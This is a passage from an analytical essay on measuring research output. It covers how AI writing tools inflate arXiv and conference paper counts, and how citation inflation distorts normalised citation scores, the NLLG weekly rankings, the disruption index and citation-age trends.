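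The reply makes a positive association likely, but it doesn't show that the association is as large as first reported. The 17% estimate has no control group, so it includes the effect of anything else that raised researchers' output between 2022 and 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused the increase. A researcher with a backlog of unpublished results, who might have published more anyway, has more reason than most to try a writing tool. The 24% to 89% range should therefore not be used to correct a publication count.

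Contaldi's finding of no visible change outside computer science before late 2025 does not contradict an effect of 7% to 17%, which would be hard to see in arXiv's totals. If a fifth of authors each posted 17% more papers, volume would rise by 3.4%, spread over several years. The standard deviation of arXiv's yearly growth rate from 1997 to 2022 was 5 percentage points. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also finds that these models still have a limited effect on research as a whole.

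*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that natural scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't. The AI they used was mostly machine-learning methods from before chatbots. The figure also compares different people, and although Hao and colleagues matched scientists on their early careers, this may not remove the advantage of working in a large laboratory with plenty of data.

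### Correcting the count

One way to correct for AI tools is to detect machine-written text. The detector in the Kusumegi study builds on work by Liang and colleagues and relies on word frequencies. Renault and colleagues describe the steps in their reconstruction. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite 20,000 human abstracts, then compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. A word that is five times as common in the rewrites adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the score of any sentence that contains it, and a word that is rarer in the rewrites lowers the score. With a total score of r for each sentence, the program finds the value of α between 0 and 1 that maximises

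Σ ln(1 − α + α·eʳ)

over the sentences of the abstract. α is the share of machine writing that best fits the words, and an abstract counts as machine-assisted if α exceeds 0.1. Analysts can also pool the sentences of thousands of abstracts and estimate one α for a whole field, which makes mistakes about single papers less important.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) looks for words that suddenly became more common than their past frequency would predict. To take invented numbers, if a word used to appear in 2% of abstracts and now appears in 12%, language models were probably used on at least 10% of abstracts. The true share may be much higher, since many machine-edited abstracts won't contain that word.

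Both methods lose accuracy over time. A detector trained on text from GPT-3.5 is less accurate on text from newer models, which write differently. Authors also learn which words look suspicious and delete them. Suppose a detector marks 15% of all abstracts, and wrongly marks 7% of those written without AI. If it catches 60% of machine-assisted abstracts, their true share is (0.15 − 0.07)/(0.60 − 0.07), or about 15%. If newer models or careful editing reduce the catch rate to 30%, the same 15% marked implies a true share of about 35%.

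Renault and colleagues got their 12% increase for 2020 to 2022 only because the detector falsely marked some abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. Randomly marking 10% of papers in their later data gave a somewhat larger increase, which suggests a false-alarm rate a little below 10%.

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not measure how many papers AI tools added. Subtracting every flagged paper would remove too many, because some people use a chatbot only to polish the English of a finished paper they would have posted anyway. The detector would also miss papers added by people who let an agent do the analysis and then write the abstract by hand. According to Contaldi, word-frequency estimates showed machine-modified text spreading most slowly in mathematics, the field where volume later surged the most.

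The alternative is to extend the earlier trend and count the papers above it as extra. This method doesn't require the papers' text or depend on how any model writes, but the result depends on the trend chosen. Contaldi finds that arXiv's total for January to September 2026 was 28% to 34% above a trend fitted to data up to November 2022, depending on where the fit begins. The excess since December 2025 is only 12% when measured against a trend fitted to data from 2022 to 2025, because that trend already includes the boom in AI research.

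A deeper problem with using extrapolation as a correction is that the corrected series cannot show that research sped up. Dividing the recent count for fields outside computer science by 1.17 gives back the old trend whether the extra papers are worthless or all contain new theorems. The method does estimate how many extra papers there are, which is useful to a moderator.

### Limits on submissions

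The growth in submissions has led arXiv to restrict what it accepts, and these restrictions now affect publication counts. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers per calendar month, and rejected submissions count toward the limit. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that arXiv says it has seen more thin papers of narrow scope, "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and dense papers written by AI.

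Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. That seems to contradict Contaldi's finding of a broad increase, but Contaldi analysed only papers that arXiv had posted, while moderators also see the papers they reject.

Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October 2026, the first month of the cap, Times Higher Education reported. That was 52% more than in October 2025 and about 4% more than in September 2026, which also had 22 weekdays.

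The effect was small partly because the cap applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. Also, more than three-quarters of mathematics papers in September had no author on more than two papers, so the cap could not have affected them.

arXiv's submission cap complicates future comparisons. Somebody with five finished papers may now post two this month, two next month and one the month after, or send some to another server, which lowers arXiv's coverage. If the cap leads people to combine three thin papers into one solid one, the count will fall with no loss of results. Avasthi objects that how fast science enters the record now depends on how much time moderators have. That applies only to people who reach the limit, but it would become a serious problem for the count if arXiv tightened the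 cap.

Conferences are also receiving more submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public under the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining the work. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions with these rules and many more without them. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

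An earlier version of STOC's call for papers required authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline. In the later explanation, the organisers publish the papers themselves. The original rule could have added hundreds of papers to arXiv in a few weeks, and an analyst who didn't know about it might have mistaken them for a burst of new research.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, now lets each author submit at most 20 papers. According to ICLR's explanation of the policy, the limit is one for papers that have no author qualified to review. About 20% of the submissions for 2026 had no such author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though they describe many as excellent.

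STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. If those figures are right, they are another reason to doubt that AI research was unaffected by the surge. Papers in arXiv's machine learning category, cs.LG, grew by only 25% in 2026. Many of the extra conference papers therefore either never reached arXiv or arrived too late for Contaldi's data.

### Cheaper papers and discoveries

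AI capability now directly affects the number of papers, because AI can shorten the time needed to produce one. For Contaldi's own study, an AI model retrieved the data, ran the analysis and drafted the text under his direction in about 3.75 hours. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

When papers take less time to produce, their number can rise with or without more discoveries. Suppose a researcher works 1,600 hours a year, and each finding takes 160 hours to reach and 40 hours to write up. The researcher then produces eight findings and eight papers a year. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways AI tools might change this.

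| Change | Findings per year | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 8 | 8 |
| Writing takes 10 hours | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Writing takes 10 hours, two papers per finding | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| Writing takes 10 hours, research takes 80 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The last two rows have the same number of papers, but the last has twice as many findings. Mathematics could be close to either row. STOC's organisers accept that AI tools now help people write papers that solve important open problems, sometimes without understanding the solution, so some of the extra papers contain new results. arXiv's complaint about salami papers is evidence that the number of papers per result also rose.

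Readers also can't sort the papers by how well they are written. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same pattern. These papers date from before AI agents could also carry out the research.

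Oddly, the clearest sign of more capable AI systems in arXiv's record is in mathematics, while the AI categories show no break in their paper counts. Contaldi advises against comparing publication counts from before and after late 2025 in the affected fields.

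## Adjusting citation counts for a growing literature

Counting citations instead of papers should give little weight to papers that nobody finds useful, but those papers still add a citation to every work on their reference lists. As more papers appear, the total number of citations grows and 100 citations mean less than they used to, an effect known as citation inflation.

### Why citations multiply

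If *n* papers appear in a year, with an average of *r* references each, the number of citations they supply to earlier work is

C = n × r

Because C is the product of *n* and *r*, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) puts growth across the sciences at 3.3% a year for papers and 1.8% for references per paper. The supply of citations therefore grows by 5.1% a year and doubles every ln 2 / 0.051 = 13.6 years.

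The two rates come from *The Memory of Science* by Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), who analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. They also fitted a curve to the total number of references and found that it grew 5.6% a year, doubling in about 12 years. Because C = n × r holds exactly, the missing half a percentage point must come from how they fitted the curves or from differences in which papers each curve covers.

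Longer reference lists can inflate citation counts even where publication volume is flat. *Nature* has published roughly the same number of articles a year for six decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) found that the journal's average article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

The supply of citations in AI has probably grown faster than in science as a whole. The number of AI publications in Stanford HAI's data grew by 8.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, continuously compounded. If AI reference lists lengthened by 1.8% a year, as in other sciences, the supply grew by 10.2% a year and doubled in under seven years. This estimate is rough because the 1.8% comes from older data on all of science, and papers in medicine, physics and other fields also cite AI papers.

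The example below shows how a growing literature affects one paper's citation count. The paper receives one in every 100,000 references in both years, so its share of researchers' attention stays the same. The numbers of papers are close to Stanford HAI's totals for 2013 and 2024, and the other inputs are invented.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 100,000 | 258,000 |
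| References per paper | 30 | 40 |
| Citations supplied | 3.00 million | 10.32 million |
| Citations to the example paper | 30 | 103 |
| Deflator | 1 | 3.44 |
| Citations after deflating | 30 | 30 |

### Dividing by the supply

The deflator in the table is the later year's citation supply divided by the earlier year's. Dividing 103 by 3.44 gives the original 30.

Real papers collect citations over many years, so an analyst has to deflate each year's citations separately. Pan and colleagues restate them all in terms of 2010:

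deflated citations = Σ c(t) × n(2010) / n(t)

Here c(t) is the number of citations received in year t, and n(t) is the number of papers published in the field that year. The formula uses papers instead of references because one paper can cite another only once, so n(t) is the most citations a paper could gain in a year. The drawback is that this version ignores the growth of reference lists. In the example, it would turn 103 citations into 40, even though the paper's share of attention had not changed.

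Pan and colleagues applied the formula to 551 biologists and physicists. It raised their citation totals by an average of 31%, and by much more for people whose careers began decades ago, when there were fewer papers to cite them. Deflating citation counts also changes how quickly research seems to go out of date. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017), a study of physics journals, notes that inflation can hide declining interest in an old paper, since the paper may still receive a steady number of citations as its share of a growing total shrinks.

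The adjustment depends heavily on which literature's growth rate the analyst uses. At the rate for all of science, 100 citations received in 2024 are equivalent to about 57 received in 2013. At the rough rate for AI, they are equivalent to about 32. If half of an AI paper's citations come from hospitals and chemistry departments, the right figure is somewhere in between, and no formula determines exactly where.

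A more basic difficulty is that new papers compete for citations as well as supplying them. If we assume for simplicity that all references go to papers from the same year, the average paper in the example receives one in 100,000 references in the earlier year and one in 258,000 in the later year. The average count therefore rises only from 30 to 40, in step with the length of reference lists, while the total supply of citations more than triples. The paper with 103 citations was average in the earlier year and is 2.58 times the average in the later one. The deflator treats these two results as equal because it measures a share of all the field's references. Comparing a paper with its contemporaries requires a different correction.

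Data on all of science are consistent with this. Petersen and colleagues report that a paper from 1965 needed about 55 citations within five years to be in the top 1%, and a paper from 2005 needed about 125. The threshold grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of reference lists and well below the 5.1% growth in supply. This increase also shows that counting only the first five years of citations, a common precaution, does not remove inflation. Old and new papers get the same time to collect citations, but more citations are made during the newer papers' five years.

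### Dividing by the field's average

Field normalisation compares each paper with its contemporaries by dividing its citations by the average for papers from the same field and year:

c_f = c / c₀

A paper with c_f = 2 has twice the average number of citations. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, tested whether the measure is fair across fields. They found very different raw counts in 14 fields, from mathematics to tropical medicine. Papers with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. After they divided the counts by the averages, the citation distributions for all the fields nearly coincided.

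Radicchi and colleagues then pooled the papers and identified the top 20% by each measure. A fair measure should put about 20% of each field's papers in that group. With raw citations, the fields' shares had a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points. With c_f, it was 1.15 points, barely more than the 1.09 they expected by chance. An aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations (c_f = 3.5) ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100 (c_f = 2.6). They caution that the first paper is not necessarily more important, since it may be a leading paper only in a very narrow specialism.

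The result from Radicchi and colleagues is less general than their title suggests. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the test on about 750,000 papers in 184 fields and included the uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. In 55 fields, fewer than 9% or more than 11% of the papers were in the top 10%, while chance would produce about 13 such fields. The shares ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood.

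Waltman and colleagues found that fields differed much more when they counted only three years of citations instead of ten, and that leaving out uncited papers reduced the number of deviating fields from 55 to 23. Normalisation therefore works worst on recent papers and on groups with many uncited papers. People who use citations to follow AI mostly want to know about the last two or three years, and many papers from those years are still uncited.

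Waltman and colleagues still defend dividing by the average. They argue that a field with a few dominant papers may really have had a few dominant contributions, and that forcing every field's citation distribution into the same shape would hide this. That seems right for comparing research groups, but a few highly cited papers can raise the average well above what most papers receive. In the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, about 72% of papers fall below the average, and the median paper has a c_f of only 0.52. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year with an average of 10 citations, and one of them then collects 10,000 more. The average rises to 20, and every other paper's score falls by half, even though its citation count hasn't changed.

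Even so, normalising by year is a clear improvement on raw averages. For example, ETO's averages, which put American AI articles well ahead of Chinese ones, pool papers from six years. Imagine two countries whose papers all have 40 citations if they date from the first three years and 10 if they date from the last three. A country with half its papers in each period averages 25. One whose output grew later, with three-quarters of its papers in the second period, averages 17.5. Their papers are equally successful at every age, and both countries would have a normalised score of 1. Part of the real gap between the United States and China may have the same cause. (The boundaries of the field matter too, because a paper on a fashionable topic scores higher when the comparison group includes quieter ones.)

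### Ranking instead of averaging

A percentile rank is the percentage of papers from the same field and year that have fewer citations. Outliers have little effect on it, because a paper with 10,000 citations takes first place but barely changes the ranks of the others. However, percentile ranks omit the size of the lead, so the top paper gets the same rank whether it is ahead by five citations or by 9,000.

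Percentiles work poorly for young papers because many of them have the same number of citations. Pan and colleagues found that about 30% of science papers from 1980 had no citations after five years, against about 10% of those from 2005. If 60% of a year's AI papers have no citations yet, they all share one rank, and a single citation moves a paper above all of them.

The number of papers in the top 1% by citations is a common measure, but it grows with the field. In Stanford HAI's data, the top 1% of AI papers grew from 1,020 in 2013 to 2,580 in 2024. A university that doubled its number of top-1% papers over those years had a smaller share of them in 2024 than in 2013. The larger total also doesn't show that the additional 1,560 papers were better than those that just missed the top 1% in 2013.

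A list of fixed length has the opposite fault, because it becomes more selective as the literature grows. Stanford HAI publishes the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, which is one in 2,580 of the papers from 2024 but would have been one in 1,020 of those from 2013. The list is still useful for comparing countries within a year. Papers with American authors fell from 64 of the 100 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, and those with Chinese authors rose from 33 to 41 (a paper with authors in both countries counts for both). Since the list always has 100 places, the American decline does not mean that American researchers wrote fewer good papers. Industry's papers on the list fell from 17 to six over the same years, even as companies' share of notable AI models kept growing. Stanford HAI also warns that the lists can change as citations accumulate.

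### Scoring papers within weeks

A paper from January has had eleven more months to collect citations than one from December, so even a yearly average is too coarse for recent work. The Natural Language Learning & Generation group (NLLG), a research group in Germany, publishes reports on the 40 most influential new AI papers on arXiv, and compares each paper only with others from the same week. In the first of these reports, Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) define the score as

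z = (c − m) / s

where m is the average number of citations among that week's papers and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts spread. A score of 3 means that a paper is three standard deviations above its week's average.

The method lets new papers compete with older ones. When Eger and colleagues collected citation counts in late July 2023, the top-ranked paper was Meta's five-month-old description of its LLaMA language model, with 874 citations. A two-month-old paper on biases in using language models as judges made the top 20 with only 14.

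However, the standard deviation varies a lot from week to week. It was 31.1 in LLaMA's week, mostly because of LLaMA itself, and 7.6 in the week after. The same paper with 100 citations would have scored 3.1 in the first week and 12.9 in the second.

Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) dealt with part of this in the second report. Scores had depended on which day a week started, so they calculated each paper's score for all seven starting days, took the average and subtracted the standard deviation to penalize instability. When they applied this to the earlier data, 36 of the top 40 papers stayed on the list. The change cannot help a paper posted on the same day as LLaMA, because the two are always in the same week.

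The scores are also hard to interpret. The NLLG reports explain them with the bell curve, where about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the average. Citation counts look nothing like a bell curve. If they did, a score of 28, which LLaMA got, would practically never occur. Pan and colleagues use a similar formula with the logarithm of citations, which suits skewed counts much better. But zero has no logarithm, so uncited papers drop out. The AI papers from one week of June 2023 in the first NLLG report averaged 0.276 citations, so at least 72% of them had none.

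The highest possible score also rises with publication volume. Suppose that one of a week's *n* papers has all the citations, *c* of them. The average is then c/n, and the standard deviation works out at c√(n − 1)/n. Putting these into the formula gives

z = (c − c/n) / (c√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

The number of citations cancels out, so no paper can score above this ceiling, however often it is cited. Doubling weekly volume raises the ceiling by about 41%.

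This probably explains an odd result in the fourth report. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) rank the technical report on Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba, first with a score of 38.4 and 320 citations. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is third with 35.3 and 8,670 citations. NLLG's data contain about 1,210 papers a week for the first nine months of 2023, when the GPT-4 report appeared, and about 1,390 a week for the whole period up to September 2024. The highest possible scores in weeks of those sizes are 34.8 and 37.3. Both papers scored slightly above these figures, so their own weeks must have been larger than average, and both were probably close to the maximum. If so, Qwen2's lead mostly reflects the number of papers posted in its week.

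Early scores are also unreliable for other reasons. Leiter and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, the database that supplies the citations, had mistakenly credited one paper with over 900 citations, enough to put it at the top of the list. They spotted the error and removed the paper, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Eighteen of the 40 papers were new to the list since the previous report, eight months earlier. Seven of those were already on arXiv then but had too few citations to qualify. One of the seven, a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, entered the list in tenth place almost a year after it was posted.

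### Fixed thresholds

Some citation rules don't correct for inflation. One is in Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, which Stanford HAI uses to compare countries and companies. The database began with *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) accepted a model as a milestone if its paper had more than 1,000 citations or it met another of their criteria. They chose models from 2020 onward subjectively, because the criteria were harder to assess for recent work.

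The threshold was still 1,000 when *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) described the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, which gives figures as of June 2026, now sets it at over 5,000. But the page for the dataset itself gives 1,000, and no entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the latest from July 2025, mentions a change.

A fivefold increase is far more than citation inflation since 2022 would justify. At the rough growth rate for AI, the supply of citations takes about 16 years to grow fivefold. The higher threshold may still be sensible if the old one had become too easy to meet. But after such a sudden jump, anyone comparing the number of notable models across years needs to know whether Epoch AI also applied the new rule to old entries.

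A model can enter the database through citations, high training cost, wide use, leading performance or historical significance, so citation inflation affects only part of the count. The cost threshold, unlike the citation threshold, adjusts as the field grows. It is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The first figure adjusts for ordinary inflation, and the second rises with spending on AI.

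Epoch AI also accepts a benchmark as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, though a benchmark can qualify in other ways. More papers pass a fixed threshold like this as the literature grows, because more papers are published and longer reference lists raise citation counts. Suppose citations follow the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, and the average paper has 15 citations in the earlier year of the example and 20 in the later one, in line with the growth of reference lists from 30 to 40. About 1.3% of the 100,000 earlier papers (1,270) would then have at least 100 citations, compared with 2.4% of the 258,000 later papers (about 6,100). The number of papers over the threshold would almost quintuple, even though the curve's shape is the same and no paper has to be any better relative to its field.

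An analyst can remove the effect of longer reference lists by replacing "over 1,000 citations" with "in the top 0.1% of its field and year", but the number of qualifying papers still grows with the field. Limiting the list to 100 papers a year removes that growth too, but then the list's length is fixed and provides no information.

### Why corrected citations cannot measure a field's progress

Every correction for citation inflation compares a paper with the rest of its field, so the comparison cancels out when the analyst adds up or averages the results for the whole field.

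| Correction | Formula | Result for the whole field, every year |
|---|---|---|
| Deflator | citations / growth in supply | Total equals the base year's supply |
| Field normalisation | citations / average | Average is 1 |
| Percentile rank | percentage of papers with fewer citations | Average is about 50, with ties split evenly |
| Weekly score | (citations − average) / standard deviation | Average is 0, before any penalty |

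These results follow from arithmetic, whatever the papers contain. If every AI researcher made discoveries twice as important in 2024 as in 2023, the average c_f would be 1 in both years. It would also be 1 if nobody discovered anything in 2024 and the papers just cited each other. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them doesn't help, because the sum of c/c₀ over *n* papers is exactly *n*. The total "normalised impact" of AI research is then the number of papers, which is the measure the analyst was trying to avoid.

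The corrections remain useful for questions about position within a field, such as whether Canadian AI papers attract more attention than French ones from the same year. Changes in position over time are meaningful too, provided that nobody mistakes them for changes in absolute quality. For one country's average to rise above 1, other countries' papers have to fall below it. (Correcting for inflation also matters for measures built from citation links, such as the disruption index, which scores whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors.)

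Pan and colleagues compare their deflator to the way economists adjust a country's output for rising prices. The comparison helps explain why old citations are worth more, but it fails on the point that matters here. A statistical office tracks the prices of goods and services whose quality stays roughly the same, such as a loaf of bread or a haircut. If the same loaf costs twice as much as it did ten years ago, the increase is inflation. The office can then divide total spending by the price index, and any remaining growth is growth in real output.

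Citations have no equivalent of the fixed basket of goods used in a price index. The basket would have to contain papers of the same quality in 2013 and 2024, so that an analyst could see how many more citations the same contribution attracts. But a paper with the same contents would no longer be a contribution in 2024, because researchers would already know the result. The citation deflator instead divides by the total supply of citations, which is like dividing a country's spending by its own growth in spending, a method that would never show an economy growing.

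Petersen and colleagues offer a reason to treat growth in the literature as inflation anyway. They caution against crediting the growth in papers to higher productivity, because the number of researchers and the money for research have grown persistently too. This is a good argument about productivity, meaning output per researcher or per dollar, but it has little bearing on progress. If twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, each is no more productive than before, but the field is moving twice as fast, and a deflated citation count would not show that increase.

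To find out whether AI research has sped up, we therefore need a measure of progress that doesn't come from publications. A benchmark is closer than any citation measure to the fixed basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. The same 500 programming problems are as hard in 2026 as they were in 2024, as long as the answers haven't entered a model's training data.

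## Measures of disruption and recency that drift as the literature grows

Citation inflation also affects some measures that depend on the pattern of citations instead of their number. The disruption index is based on which papers later authors cite together, and citation age is the age of the papers they cite. The disruption index falls when reference lists get longer, and references get younger when publication volume grows faster, even if researchers have equally good ideas and read in the same way as before.

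### How the disruption index works

The disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption), rests on a simple idea about breakthroughs. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it and stop citing the papers it built on. If it only refines earlier work, they will cite both. To score a paper, an analyst sorts the papers of the following years, usually five, into three groups:

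- nᵢ papers cite the scored paper but none of its references.
- nⱼ papers cite the scored paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

The score runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). Suppose paper F cites two earlier papers, A and B. Over the next five years, four papers cite F alone, one cites F and A, and three cite A or B but not F. F scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1 + 3), or 0.375. Now suppose F had the same content but a longer reference list, adding first C, which 12 other papers cite in those five years, and then D, a standard method that another 280 papers cite.

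| References in F | nᵢ | nⱼ | nₖ | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 1 | 295 | 0.01 |

The same five papers cite F each time, and four of them still cite none of F's references. Longer reference lists in the later papers can also change the sign of F's score. If two of those four had added a routine reference to D, nᵢ would be 2, nⱼ would be 3, and F would score −0.003.

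Petersen and colleagues rewrite the index to show where the drift comes from:

CD = CDnok / (1 + R), where CDnok = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ) and R = nₖ/(nᵢ + nⱼ)

CDnok, the same index without nₖ, is 0.6 in every row of the table, but R rises from 0.6 to 59. Petersen and colleagues reason that nₖ grows with both the number of papers and the length of their reference lists, while nᵢ + nⱼ grows only with the number of papers. The number of papers cancels out of R, so R grows in proportion to list length and CD shrinks towards zero.

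### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. They scored 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the drop in the average score at around 90%. An earlier version, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reports that scores fell fastest in the early part of the period and, for patents, began to level off between 2000 and 2005. It also includes evidence that doesn't use citations. The words in titles became less varied, especially before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents, and authors increasingly reused combinations of words from earlier titles.

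Petersen and colleagues attributed the decline to citation inflation. They simulated 150 years of a literature in which papers cite one another by fixed rules and nothing represents innovation. The number of papers grew at the rate observed across the sciences. When every paper had 25 references, the average score rose. When reference lists started at five and also grew at the observed rate, the score fell about as far and as fast as in the real data. When the researchers capped the growing lists at 25 references, the fall reversed. In the simulation, growth in the number of papers did not lower the score unless reference lists also grew.

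Among 3 million real papers from 1990 to 2009, they found that a paper with 50 references scored about 0.06 lower than one with five, after adjusting for year, team size and citations. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, also compared two formats in the journal *PNAS*, one of which allowed longer articles and so had longer reference lists. They count the result as further evidence that length lowers the score, though researchers who choose the longer format may also do different kinds of work. In 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, they found no trend larger than noise once they controlled for such factors, and a slight rise after 2005. This only partly answers Park's team, who found the fastest decline in earlier decades.

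Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a different fault. If a database lists no references for a paper, nⱼ and nₖ must be zero, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 once anyone cites it. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with perfect scores from the published charts, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had them.

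Records without references get a perfect score of 1, which raises the average considerably because most other papers score close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the records from 1950 lack references and the rest average 0.02, giving an overall average of 0.118. If only 1% of the records from 2010 lack references, the average is 0.030, a fall of three-quarters with no change in the other papers. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents.

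Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were worse than their own. Holst's team had relied heavily on SciSciNet, an open database, because the Web of Science licence did not let Park's team share the data. Park and colleagues found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. The Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst's team had looked up, and it had the references for 45 of those.

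Park and colleagues then removed the records without references and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also ran the critics' regression, which includes a separate term for papers without references. The predicted score for papers fell by 0.082, which is close to the 0.091 gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

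The reply makes it hard to argue that missing references explain the whole decline, but citation inflation remains a possible explanation. Percentiles make the change look large because scores are so tightly packed around zero that a tiny shift moves a paper past many others. Petersen and colleagues had already made this objection to another study. The critics also disagree about whether Park's original regression controlled for the length of each paper's reference list. Holst and colleagues write that it did, while Petersen and colleagues write that it did not.

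*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then, Holst's title had become more cautious, stating that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. In a press release from VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, his co-author Vincent Ginis still maintains that almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this isn't evidence that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the reply refutes the criticism. According to The Economist, the two teams even disagree about whether Holst properly reconstructed the Web of Science analysis. In October, Curry (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as not yet fully resolved.

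Park's team also points to the number of studies that agree with it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which the team wrote with two colleagues, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. But many of them apply the same index, or a similar one, to overlapping databases, so they would share any bias from longer reference lists. Wu and colleagues argue that a mechanical bias would affect every field, whereas disruption has risen in some, such as fetal surgery. That doesn't follow, because reference lists and database quality can change at different speeds in different fields. The studies of car models, mobile phones and Brazilian music don't use citations, but a finding that new phones have become less surprising is weak evidence of a decline in physics.

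Even if the trend in the disruption index were free of distortion, the index might not measure innovation. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) criticises the index for sorting papers by how later authors cite them, without analysing their content. The University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* says that if two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other, the index can rank one paper at the top and the other at the bottom. According to *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026), Huang and Xie's alternative index is much better at identifying work that won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

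### The age of cited work

Citation age is the number of years between a paper and the works it cites. The average depends on how fast the literature has been growing, because a fast-growing literature consists mostly of recent papers. A falling average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are forgetting older work, though people often conclude that it does.

Suppose that authors pick their references at random from everything published so far. If volume grows at a continuous rate g, then for every paper published now there are e^(−ga) papers of age a. The mean age of the references is

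∫ a·e^(−ga) da / ∫ e^(−ga) da = 1/g

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. At 9% annual growth, g is ln 1.09, or 0.086, and the mean age is about 11.6 years. At 24% growth, g is 0.215 and the mean age is 4.6 years. Authors in both fields are equally willing to cite old papers, but the faster field has relatively few of them.

The formula applies only when growth has been steady for a long time. If a field that had always grown by 9% a year switched to 24%, the mean age would fall from 11.6 years to 8.3 in the first nine years and would take decades to reach 4.6.

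In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) analysed the references of about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. They found that the mean age of the references in the AI categories fell from above 12 years to below seven. They attribute this to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge rather than to a bias peculiar to natural language processing (NLP).

The hypothetical switch to 24% growth produces a fall of 3.3 years over the same length of time, up to two-thirds of what Nguyen and Eger observed. The assumption is plausible, since the number of papers at five leading AI conferences grew by about 26% a year from 2014 to 2024. Authors may still have developed a stronger preference for new work, but a large change in preference isn't needed to explain the figures.

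Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Citation Amnesia*, a study of about 240 million papers in 20 fields. They found that citation age had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in natural language processing and 5.5% in machine learning. The decline remained when they controlled for the volume of papers, so they doubt that growth in publications directly drives it. However, the formula for expected citation age does not include the number of papers. A field with a thousand papers a year and one with a million have the same expected citation age if they have grown at the same rate, so adjusting for size alone would miss the effect of growth.

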